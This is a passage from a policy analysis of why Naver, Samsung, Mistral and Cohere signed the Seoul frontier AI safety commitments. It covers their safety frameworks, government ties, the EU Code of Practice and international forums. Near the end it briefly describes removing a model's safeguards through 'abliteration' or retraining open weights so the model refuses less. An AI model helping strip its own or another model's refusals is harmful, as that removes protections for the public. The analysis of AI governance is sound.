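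In this case, a Seoul signatory did beat a company that had not signed. Safety might have been among the unnamed factors, and a government buying a model that understands cyberattacks ought to care how the developer controls it, but there is no direct evidence that the government asked. By then Naver had also replaced the framework that would have been most useful for answering that question. Under the 2024 matrix, a cybersecurity model would be a special-purpose system, so Naver would have to restrict it to authorised users or withhold it. The 2026 matrix puts such a model in its strictest row only if cybersecurity counts as one of the law's high-impact areas.

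Naver is also pursuing military customers. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) describes a seminar that Naver Cloud held in June 2026 on using sovereign AI for defence. *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* (Chiang, 2026) reports that, after its defeat in the national contest, the company set up a defence team and sent engineers to adapt its products to military systems. Armed forces do not want to send their data abroad, which makes a domestic supplier attractive. The AI Basic Act does not apply to defence and national security, so the legal category that Naver relies on for its strictest row may not cover this work.

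Naver has close ties to the government. Ha Jung-woo led Naver's Future AI Center, which had a central role in the 2024 framework, and later became the president's senior secretary for AI. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) reports that he chaired a meeting of the national AI strategy committee in November 2026 as its standing vice-chair. His appointment suggests that the government valued expertise from Naver, but it did not protect Naver in the contest, which took place while he was advising the president.

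### Selling sovereign AI abroad

Naver was fairly open about the commercial purpose of its framework. Its announcement had a headline about building a "Secure Sovereign AI Ecosystem", and it planned to develop sovereign AI with foreign governments and companies. Choi Soo-yeon, its chief executive, linked further work on the framework to Naver's global expansion. These statements are better evidence of motive than most public statements, because companies often give only noble reasons for their safety policies.

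The Korea Herald (2024) reported in July that Naver's founder and chief executive had met Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and that Naver wanted to develop language models for the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A government in either region might reasonably worry about buying an AI system from a foreign company, and a published safety policy would give its officials something to show their critics. But these were only plans, and no contract is known in which a foreign buyer cited the framework or the Seoul commitments.

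In December 2024 Naver presented its AI policies at an event at the UN in Geneva that South Korea's mission there helped to organise. Naver's speaker concentrated on the company's 2022 ethics procedure, although he also covered the new framework (Naver, 2024). Much of what Naver showed foreign officials therefore existed before it signed the Seoul commitments.

The largest recent deals are about computing. In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $1 billion for 4.5% of Naver (Lee, *Nvidia invests $1 bil. in Naver for 4.5% stake*, 2026). Nvidia and the Canadian investor Brookfield also committed $10 billion to Naver's data centre project (The Korea Times, *Naver wins $10 bil. investment from Nvidia, Brookfield*, 2026). Naver's data centre in Sejong is to be the core of a Korean "sovereign AI factory". Yet the project's first customer is an American company, which will pay 2 trillion won (about $1.5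 billion) for computing services (Lee, *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm*, 2026).

That customer's business is running AI models for others. It needs electricity, chips and reliable service from Naver, and has little reason to care how Naver classifies the risks of HyperCLOVA X. Nvidia had also made the Seoul commitments by then, but it had a simpler reason to invest in a company that was about to buy many of its chips.

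### Samsung, which makes chips and puts AI in phones

Samsung planned its consumer products around the on-device models that its framework covers. Samsung's *Revolutionising Everyday Devices Using On-Device AI* (2024) advertised that these models work without a server or network connection, which makes them quick and keeps personal data private.

The framework fits those products well. Staff test each model in four stages: they decide which threats to consider, design the tests, run them, and later check that the developers have fixed the problems. If a model does badly, the developers can retrain it or choose a safer one.

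An AI model that works offline on a phone can give harmful answers without Samsung noticing, so Samsung has to find most faults before it sells the phone. But a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be among the world's most capable, and Samsung's tests for faults such as bias would not show whether a model could help design a weapon.

A framework for frontier AI starts from that possibility. Samsung does include "dangerous information", which overlaps with misuse, among the risks it checks for in generative AI, but it has published no threshold for that risk.

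Samsung also has different interests from a chip buyer such as G42. It sells memory chips and designs processors, including the Exynos chips it promotes for running AI on phones, so it benefits when other companies build more AI, whether or not its own models are good. Samsung would lose very little by promising to hold back a dangerous model of its own, but it could lose a lot if AI development slowed worldwide.

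Samsung's reasons to want Washington's goodwill concern trade. In September 2026 The Korea Herald reported that the US Commerce Secretary was considering tariffs on chip companies that do not build in the United States. A chip maker could avoid such tariffs by building an American factory, but a policy on biological weapons would not help it do so.

Samsung did not need the pledge to become a national champion either. Its chairman spoke to the leaders at Seoul because Samsung was already one of the country's most important companies. It was not one of the five companies chosen to lead teams in the sovereign model contest, and it takes part in a government-led forum on standards for industrial AI. Both facts suggest that its place in national AI policy depends on its hardware and factories. Samsung also does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on its ethics page, which would be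 odd if it wanted to profit from them.

### Did the pledge add anything?

Naver had a reputation for AI safety before May 2024. It had published its ethics principles three years earlier and, like Samsung, had attended the first safety summit at Bletchley. The pledge put Naver on a short international list, and the framework let it claim the first AI safety system of its kind in South Korea, both of which were useful for publicity. The clearest benefit was probably to its sales pitch, because when Naver offered to build AI for foreign governments, it could now point to a document that treated local culture as a safety issue.

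The pledge's effect in South Korea is hard to detect. Four of the five companies first chosen to lead teams for a national model had not signed at Seoul, so signing was plainly not a condition of state support. Naver later won public work in cybersecurity, but the ministry's stated reasons for choosing it could have applied equally to a capable company that had not signed.

Even a small benefit would have made signing worthwhile, since it required little of either company and refusing would have embarrassed their own government.

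The government may yet give safety more weight. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a separate attempt to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones. The plan includes 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and participating companies must match the state's money. Work is due to begin in March 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. If the ministry asked applicants how they would handle severe risks, Naver could give a better answer by using its 2024 framework than the one it uses now.

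## Why did Mistral publish nothing and Cohere a narrow framework?

Mistral and Cohere both offer businesses and governments a way to use AI without depending on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and both have played down the catastrophic risks that the Seoul thresholds mainly address. Apart from signing the commitments, neither company is known to have publicly promised to withhold a model that proves too dangerous. Mistral is not known to have published a framework, and Cohere's omits that promise and covers the everyday risks that worry its customers.

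The most likely reason for the difference is that Cohere could use a safety document to sell its models, while a promise to withhold models would have undercut what Mistral was selling. The French government could have pressed Mistral for a framework anyway, but there is no sign that it did.

### Mistral and the French state

France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in Mistral's first funding round in June 2023. Cédric O, who was France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser and shareholder.

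That autumn the EU was finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties on developers of large general-purpose models. Mistral argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, as earlier drafts had done, and leave the underlying models largely alone. In November, France, Germany and Italy took much the same position and proposed codes of conduct instead of legal duties. They lost most of the argument in December, when negotiators agreed on some duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

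Five months later, Mistral signed the Seoul commitments. They let companies set their own thresholds and carried no penalty, so they were close to what France had wanted instead of a law. It is easy to see why Mistral signed, but its failure to publish a framework is more awkward, because a company that argues for self-regulation has a particular reason to show that it works.

France also hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due, so President Macron had the same reason to want a framework from Mistral as the South Korean president had to want signatures from Naver and Samsung. He promoted the company, however, by urging viewers in a television interview just before the summit to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

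The summit put little pressure on companies that had missed the deadline. Google's chief executive said there that the biggest risk "could be missing out", according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's chief executive called the event a "missed opportunity" because it lacked urgency about the dangers. A government that wanted to attract investment and promote its own AI company had little to gain by pointing out that the company was late.

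Mistral has since tied its business more closely to national security. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) describes a National Assembly hearing that May, a few weeks after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Most European institutions could not use it. "You can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos," Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the deputies. He warned that doing so would make France irreparably dependent on a foreign supplier.

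Mistral is thus a national champion whose government seems to have wanted speed and independence from it more than safety paperwork.

### What Mensch thinks of extreme risk

Mensch has publicly expressed doubts about extreme AI risks. In April 2024, a month before Mistral signed, Business Insider quoted him as saying that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God", in which he did not believe. In another interview that year, he said the debate about existential risk, including the claim that language models could help people make biological weapons, was ill-defined and lacked scientific evidence. The Future of Life Institute collected these remarks along with a later one from Le Monde, in which he called many warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics".

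Mensch told Le Monde that the biggest risk from AI in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote. Naver's founder had made a similar argument at Seoul, and both men's companies sold the remedy they proposed, models made outside America. Mensch added that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to obtain rules that would lock out smaller competitors.

His tone has hardened. In September 2026 he said that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

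Mensch's views explain why Mistral would put little effort into thresholds for catastrophe, but not why it signed a text built around them. Perhaps he saw no harm in a promise about events he did not expect, or did not want to leave the discussions to the Americans. His views also do not fully explain why Mistral published nothing afterwards, because a sceptic can write a framework that sets out his doubts and names the test result that would change his mind. Cohere's framework sets out its doubts but does not name such a result.

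### Last of nine

The Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points. Mistral came last with an average of 0.33, an F. DeepSeek was next to last with 0.47, and Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

Mistral got an F in every area except information sharing, where it got a D-minus. No other company got a lower grade in any of the six areas.

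Some of this reflects missing documents. The institute found no safety framework from Mistral, no description of how it wants its models to behave, and no policy on telling governments about serious incidents. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral had also submitted nothing to the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, although France is a G7 member and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted reports.

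The grade for current harms is harder to dismiss because it is based partly on standard tests of how models behave. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on those tests than the other companies.

Mensch could fairly object that the institute campaigns on the risks he doubts, and that one of the six areas it graded is existential safety. But six of the nine companies got an F in that area, so it did little to put Mistral last. The institute also deliberately included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral's inclusion in the index is weaker evidence than it seems that its models were among the world's best.

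The only entry in Mistral's favour in the index is that the company signed the EU Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What the EU Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

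For such a model, a signatory has to adopt a safety framework and supply it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. The Code is more specific than the Seoul commitments about what goes into it:

- The company sets clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, justifies them and leaves a margin for error.
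- It examines four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
- It reports serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on how bad they are, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

By signing, Mistral agreed to assess the risks of biological weapons and loss of control in any model advanced enough to be covered by the commitments, whatever its chief executive, Mensch, thinks of those risks. The fourth risk, manipulation, is close to the one he says he fears most.

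The public may see very little of the framework. The AI Office receives the full version, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may also remove sensitive details. A company could therefore comply with the Code for some time without outsiders learning its thresholds.

### Has Mistral filed or published a framework since June?

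No published framework from Mistral has been found since the institute stopped collecting evidence. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, mentions that Mistral offers technical documentation for several models and an "AI Governance Hub" with material on risk, but these are not known to include a framework with thresholds for severe risks.

It is unknown whether Mistral has filed a framework with the AI Office, since a filing would normally stay confidential. Mistral may well have had to file one, because the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Mistral trained its latest flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised peak, together they would do 3.8 × 10^18 a second and pass the threshold after about 2.6 million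 seconds, or 30 days. Companies commonly train flagship models for a month or more, so Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold or come close to it.

The European Commission can now ask companies for information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or recall them were due to start only on 2 August 2026. Mistral released Large 4 two months after that date.

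### Mistral's best defence

Mistral is not known to have explained why it published no framework. Judging by what the company has said on other subjects, its best defense would be that its models were not at the frontier, that open release is itself a safeguard, and that European law has replaced the voluntary commitment.

In February 2025 Mistral could reasonably have argued that it had no frontier model, since its models trailed those of the leading American companies. As with TII, the lack of a frontier model would have left it little to assess but would not clearly have excused it from publishing. G42 and Naver both published frameworks, though they had less claim than Mistral to be at the frontier.

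Mistral has since weakened this argument by announcing Large 4, on 6 October 2026, under the heading "Frontier performance". The model has a trillion parameters, and Mistral says it ranks among the world's top five on an independent index of how well AI finds and fixes security flaws. In one of the index's tests, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model.

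Mistral explains that some of the best closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, get almost no points because they refuse to do the task. The score therefore depends on whether a model attempts the task as well as on its skill. Large 4 is still behind in other fields. In a blind comparison of code quality that Mistral ran with an outside firm, professional annotators gave it 3.74 out of 5, against 4.22 for Claude Opus 5. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that independent tests exposed gaps in the model's programming ability but supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity.

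Mistral advertises Large 4 as exceptional in cybersecurity, the field where a threshold would be most useful. Cyberattack is one of the severe risks that safety frameworks most often cover, and whether a model refuses a request matters to an attacker as much as the model's knowledge. Mistral can still say that Large 4 is not a frontier model overall.

### Is open release a safeguard?

Mistral has released the weights of many of its models since 2023, and the models have grown quickly. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 under a permissive licence, has 675 billion parameters, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. Large 4 followed less than a year later.

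The company makes a serious argument for this practice. People who defend software often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and closed models may refuse to help them, while criminals trick the same models into helping. A business that loses access to its AI supplier during an attack is also in trouble, but no outsider can switch off a model that it runs on its own machines.

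The Seoul text does not forbid open release, and it allows a company to define thresholds by the safeguards in place and the setting in which people will use a model. Mistral could therefore have written a framework arguing that an open cybersecurity model helps defenders more than attackers, and saying what evidence would show the opposite. But the text does require the company to make this judgement before release, against a limit it has already set. That matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because Mistral cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

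Mistral did arrange outside testing of Large 4. For most of October, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities had access to a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". The commitments encourage this kind of testing, and Mistral deserves some credit for it. But before the testers had finished, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It released them on schedule, and it is not known to have said what finding would have made it change its mind.

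From then on, anyone with enough hardware could retrain the model to refuse less, so the restriction to vetted users protected the public for about three weeks. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive servers, which are an obstacle, but a well-funded criminal group or a hostile state could rent or buy them.

Mistral also calls its models auditable, which is only partly true. The European Open Source AI Index found that Mistral had released the weights of Large 3 but no training code, paper or information about its training data. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, but without a published framework they cannot tell which dangerous abilities Mistral looked for.

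### Do EU duties replace the pledge?

This is the best of the three arguments. A company that accepts legal duties enforced by a regulator has arguably done more than one that posts a document on its website and can ignore it. Mensch has come to accept the AI Act. In 2025 he described it as far from ideal but in a "workable state", according to an MLex report that the Future of Life Institute cites.

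The Code appeared five months after the Paris summit, so Mistral could not have been relying on it when the company missed the deadline in February 2025. At most, Mistral could have expected something like it, since drafting had started the previous autumn.

The Seoul commitments also include publishing the framework, which the Code mostly does not require. Their exceptions for commercial secrets and dangerous details do not let a company withhold the whole framework. Publishing a framework written for regulators is feasible. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet Californian and European law, and the institute's graders could read and quote it.

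If Mistral has filed a good framework with the AI Office, it has done much of what the commitments were meant to achieve, but it has still broken its promise to publish.

### Why not publish something short?

Mistral could easily have written a short paper making these arguments, and doing so would have spared it the worst headlines. The weakness of its models does not fully explain why it didn't.

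Mistral may have published nothing because the central Seoul promise conflicts with its sales pitch, which is that customers get control. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company aimed Large 4 at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Such customers want to hear that nobody can take the model away or decide which uses are too dangerous. In a Seoul-style framework, Mistral would be telling them that it might hold back its next model or release it only behind its own filters, which is what it criticises its American competitors for doing.

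It may also be that nobody with influence over Mistral asked it for a framework. Microsoft, which had published its own framework, was an investor, but its stake was small and no known agreement bound Mistral the way one bound G42. The French government had other priorities. In February 2025 the Midas Project named Mistral among the companies that had fallen short of the commitments, but little seems to have followed.

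Both explanations fit a company that signed because the hosts asked and the text required little at first. Mistral's signing of the Code is evidence that it will sign stricter documents when a law backs them.

### Cohere's framework

Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, and linked it to the Seoul commitments. In the same announcement, it said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments already face.

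The framework is 19 pages long and concerns AI for companies. Cohere (2025) argues that a model's danger depends on who uses it, through what product and with which data. A tool that lets bank staff search internal documents is a different case from a chatbot open to everyone. Many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see how the models are used.

Cohere divides the risks into malicious use, such as cybercrime, and harmful answers in ordinary use. It then rates four examples by how likely and severe they are in a business setting.

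| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software for a company that holds private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

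Cohere's framework is more useful than it may seem to readers interested only in catastrophes. An employer is far more likely to reject good candidates because of a biased summary than to discover that an employee is a terrorist, and few other frameworks rank risks so plainly.

The two low ratings depend on who the customer is, because Cohere reasons that employers already control what their staff do with company systems. That is sensible for a bank, but Cohere has let researchers download the weights of models such as Command R+, and no employer supervises everyone who downloads them. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but it gives no ratings for that case or for open weights.

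### The "bright line"

Signatories agreed to define the point at which risk becomes intolerable. Cohere's nearest equivalent is a "bright line" under which a model is ready for release if tests show no significant regression from the previous version. The modelling team runs the final evaluation, and the chief scientist approves the release under authority delegated by the chief executive.

This rule would catch a new model that had become ruder, more biased or easier to hack. It has two weaknesses as a threshold for severe risk. One is that small declines can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and that Cohere treats a drop of fewer than 10 refusals as insignificant. If each of the next five versions refuses 8 fewer than the last, all five pass, but the number of harmful answers rises from 50 to 90. Cohere does track some results over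 time, which might reveal the trend.

The greater weakness is that the rule tests only for drops in safety and performance scores, and a new dangerous ability lowers neither. A model that had become good enough to help design a virus could pass if it refused as often as its predecessor, and would strictly count as an improvement.

Cohere has therefore published a test that a model can fail, which Samsung and Mistral have not, but the test does not measure the kind of danger the commitments were written to address. This helps explain why SaferAI gave the framework only 8%.

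### Why Cohere sets the worst cases aside

Unlike most companies that leave out extreme risks, Cohere explains why. Other developers set thresholds for abilities related to radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere describes this approach but declines to follow it, arguing that studies of the likelihood of these dangers lack mature methods and often include no clear account of how an ability would lead to real harm.

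Its main example is biology. Making a weapon involves obtaining materials, doing laboratory work and arranging delivery, as well as finding information, and Cohere complains that existing research deals mostly with information. It adds that researchers had not systematically compared language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere supports this by linking to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 paper that some of its staff co-wrote.

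The criticism had some merit in early 2025, and part of it still holds. The best way to settle the question is an experiment in which some people attempt a dangerous task with a model and others attempt it without one. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine companies and found in June 2026 that none had run such an experiment on the flagship model being assessed.

Weak evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is absent. The Seoul signatories agreed to look for severe risks and decide beforehand what would be intolerable, which is most useful while the facts are uncertain. Cohere limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". A company that followed this rule strictly would not prepare for a new kind of harm until somebody could observe it.

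Part of the argument is also now out of date. The institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026 and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Cohere had at least listed malware, but it rated the likelihood as low because of who its customers were, and it had no threshold for model capability.

### Earlier pledges

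Seoul was at least Cohere's third voluntary pledge in nine months. In September 2023 it joined the White House commitments with a second group of companies, and later that month it signed Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI. By May 2024, signing such pledges was close to routine for Cohere, so its Seoul signature is weak evidence of any special motive.

In 2023, Cohere agreed to a White House text that called for companies to test their models with significant attention to several dangers, including biological, chemical and radiological risks and a model's ability to copy itself. Yet in its 2025 framework, Cohere declined to set thresholds for some of these dangers. It could reply that it had since studied the evidence and found it insufficient. It may also have run the tests without setting thresholds, but the framework does not describe any such tests.

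### Governments as customers and funders

Canada has treated Cohere as its leading AI company. In December 2024 the federal government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power, and in August 2025 the two signed an agreement to explore using Cohere's technology in the public service.

Cohere cannot have won the first of these because of its framework, which it published two months later. It signed the Seoul commitments early enough for them to help, but Ottawa's stated aim was to build computing capacity in Canada, and Cohere was the country's best-known developer of large language models whether it signed or not. Canadian officials would also have been more likely to care about Canada's own voluntary code.

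The link between Cohere's framework and sales is much easier to document, mostly in the United States. In June 2025 Cohere (2025) announced a partnership with Second Front, an American company that helps software suppliers meet government security rules. Cohere cited its framework as a reason defence and intelligence agencies could trust its models. Carahsoft, a large distributor of technology to American public bodies, offers the framework as a white paper. The text there describes Cohere's approach as "specifically designed for public sector deployment" and emphasises control over data and federal security standards.

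In May 2026 Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which lets American federal agencies use a cloud service for their most sensitive unclassified data (Second Front, 2026). That approval depends on detailed security controls, and there is no evidence that the Seoul pledge or the framework counted towards it. But the framework had already covered access controls, penetration tests and isolated servers at length, and such buyers ask about these subjects.

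### Sales, standing or an argument about risk?

The best explanation for Cohere's framework is that it helped the company sell to cautious buyers. Cohere wrote about its customers' worries in their own terms, and the document ended up in a distributor's catalogue. Of the six companies, Cohere most clearly used its framework to sell to named kinds of buyer. The sales motive explains less about why Cohere signed in May 2024, when it had not yet written anything and was mostly continuing a habit of signing.

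There is less evidence that Cohere published its framework to gain standing in Canada. It already had that standing, and its announcement of the framework mentioned the British government's part in the Seoul commitments but not the Canadian government.

Cohere also seems to have wanted to shift the discussion to other risks. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, used his comment at Seoul to direct attention to misinformation, bias and data security, and nine months later Cohere made that preference policy in its framework. A company interested only in sales could have left out nuclear weapons and self-replication without comment. Cohere instead argued with the researchers who study them, which does nothing to reassure customers such as banks. It also had the text reviewed by researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are known mainly for work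 on rights and the social effects of technology, while G42 went to METR and SaferAI.

The two motives support each other. If the risks that matter are the ones companies already face in their offices, then a supplier that specialises in security is the safest one to buy from, and the expensive tests that larger developers run are irrelevant. That doesn't make Cohere insincere, since Gomez was saying much the same thing before the framework existed. But Cohere has not insisted on its own definition of risk everywhere. It later signed the EU Code, which would require it to examine risks from weapons and loss of control if it built a model advanced enough to be covered.

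## Did signing give these companies a say in international rules?

The available evidence suggests that signing gave the six companies little say in international rules. There is no documented case of any of them changing the wording of an agreed text, though Cohere and Mistral have since met heads of government and Cohere has joined three more company pledges. Invitations seem to have depended more on a company's home country than on its signing the Seoul commitments, and publishing a safety framework made no visible difference.

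### Why a signature might buy a seat

In 2024, companies could reasonably hope that signing would give them a say in international rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that voluntary commitments could grow into an informal industry consensus and set a minimum standard for guarding against the worst risks. Companies that help form such a consensus can build their own practices into it. Regulators may later adopt those practices because companies have already shown that they are feasible.

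If Korean officials had recommended Naver's quarterly evaluation schedule abroad, for example, and a standards body had adopted it, American developers would have had to follow a Korean company's rule. Naver would not have had to change anything.

The Seoul text offered companies two ways to influence international rules. The companies agreed to contribute to international standards, and their home governments were to have input into the thresholds. This had some value for a company in Toronto or Abu Dhabi, which would otherwise have to follow rules that Americans and Europeans wrote.

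A company's name on a list proves only that it was present. A company was consulted if governments asked what it wanted and it told them. To show that it shaped the outcome, we would need either an earlier draft and a final text that had moved towards the company's position, or a negotiator who said the company had influenced the result.

### Where the six turned up

Several of the later forums were government summits, while others were narrower. Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023, companies use a system hosted by the OECD to report how they manage AI risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety from a meeting President Macron hosted in November 2026.

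| Forum | Which of the six took part | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul AI Business Pledge, May 2024 | Naver, Samsung and Cohere signed | Present |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Unclear who spoke | No known influence |
| Hiroshima reporting, from February 2025 | Mistral had not reported by June 2026; unclear for the other five | No known influence |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Cohere signed the company commitments; Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote | Present |
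| G7 meeting, June 2026 | Cohere and Mistral attended | Cohere consulted, Mistral at least present |
| Frontier Model Forum | No known members among the six | No known influence |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cohere and Mistral signed | Present; one clause suits Mistral |

Hosts tended to bring their own companies. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists fourteen original signatories, six of them Korean. The six included LG AI Research and SK Telecom, which had not signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. In New Delhi, four of the eleven companies named in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, were Indian. That list may be incomplete, because in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian minister calls twelve people to the stage, using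 only their first names.

The G7 meeting is better evidence that invitations did not depend on signing in Seoul. SecurityWeek reported that the heads of several smaller AI companies attended, including Mistral of France, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of the United Kingdom. Counting Cohere of Canada, there was a smaller company from every G7 country except the United States, which had much larger companies to send. Of these six, only Mistral and Cohere had made the Seoul commitments.

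The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six companies among the Paris Call's ten signatories. G42, TII, Naver and Samsung, all from countries outside the G7, are not among them. They might still join, because the declaration remained open to new signatories and Bahrain, which is also outside the G7, had signed.

Governments did not visibly reward companies for keeping their Seoul promise to publish frameworks on severe risks, either. G42 and Naver had published theirs, but neither appears among the companies at the G7 meeting or on the Paris Call. Mistral had not published one, yet its chief executive gave a keynote in New Delhi and attended the G7. A company that mainly wanted governments to listen to it would have learned that it didn't need to publish a framework.

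Cohere is the exception to the pattern of hosts inviting companies from their own countries. The Canadian company signed pledges in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris. Hosts may have wanted a developer that was neither American nor Chinese, and Cohere had been signing such documents since 2023.

### Cultural and linguistic diversity

If a Korean company influenced an international text, it was most likely on the subject of culture. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, told the leaders at Seoul that the world needed many models suited to different cultures. In that day's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024, copy from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), governments called for policies that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity". The next day, Naver and the other signatories of the business pledge promised to make their AI solutions "regionally and culturally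 appropriate".

This sequence is weak evidence that Lee's speech influenced the declaration. Officials usually settle a declaration before the leaders meet, so the speech probably came too late. Naver could have pressed Korean officials on the point beforehand, but there is no known record of it doing so.

The business pledge also looks more like the host government's work than Naver's, though it is unclear who drafted it. Its three headings of responsible development, innovation and equitable benefits correspond to the summit's official themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity. The companies promised to help small firms, bring AI into traditional industries and train workers, which are all common aims of industrial policy. South Korea's science minister announced the pledge alongside company representatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*.

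Samsung seems to have taken its wording from the government. The Korea Times reported that Samsung's chairman promised to join international efforts to create "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, the same three adjectives used in the Declaration's title.

Language came up again in New Delhi, where companies voluntarily committed to improve AI testing in different languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes plans for shared datasets and benchmarks in under-represented languages. The companies also committed to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effect on jobs and productivity.

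Cohere had an obvious interest in the second commitment. Its research arm, Cohere Labs, used the summit to launch downloadable models covering more than 70 languages. But India, the host, has many languages of its own and didn't need a Canadian company to suggest the idea. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, credit years of research and advocacy by specialists in language technology.

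The commitment has since become relevant to severe risks. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which links to the New Delhi text, warned against testing models only in English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some dangerous knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so English-only tests may understate what a model can tell an attacker.

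G42, one of the six, had said 17 months earlier that its deeper evaluations might include languages such as Arabic and Hindi. The Forum, which American companies founded, later described such testing as an emerging industry practice. This is some evidence that developers outside the United States notice things that others miss. But there is no sign that the Forum took the idea from G42, and anyone who tested a multilingual model could have thought of it, so this is not evidence of influence.

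### Open models

The statement that 58 countries signed at the Paris summit in February 2025 was more favourable to Mistral. It called for "open" AI and warned against "market concentration", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Both phrases suit Mistral, a French company that gives away model weights and competes with much larger American firms. But they suited the French government too, which co-hosted the summit with India. They also suited China, which signed the statement and whose developers release many open models. The phrases could therefore have been included without Mistral asking for them.

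The Paris Call of November 2026 is a stronger candidate. In the version Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. They add that the response should preserve "the benefits of open-weight development" for research, innovation and safety.

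Another phrase helps developers of open models, though less obviously. The signatories promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". Mistral could not have kept the promise without that qualification, because it cannot control the copies of its models that other people have downloaded.

If any of the six companies has shaped an agreed text, it is most likely through this clause. Mistral had a clear interest in it, a friendly host, and was among the signatories. But Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing open models, also signed, as did Black Forest Labs, which has released image models for download. The French government might also have insisted on the clause on its own initiative. Earlier drafts with the negotiators' comments could settle the matter, but none has come to light.

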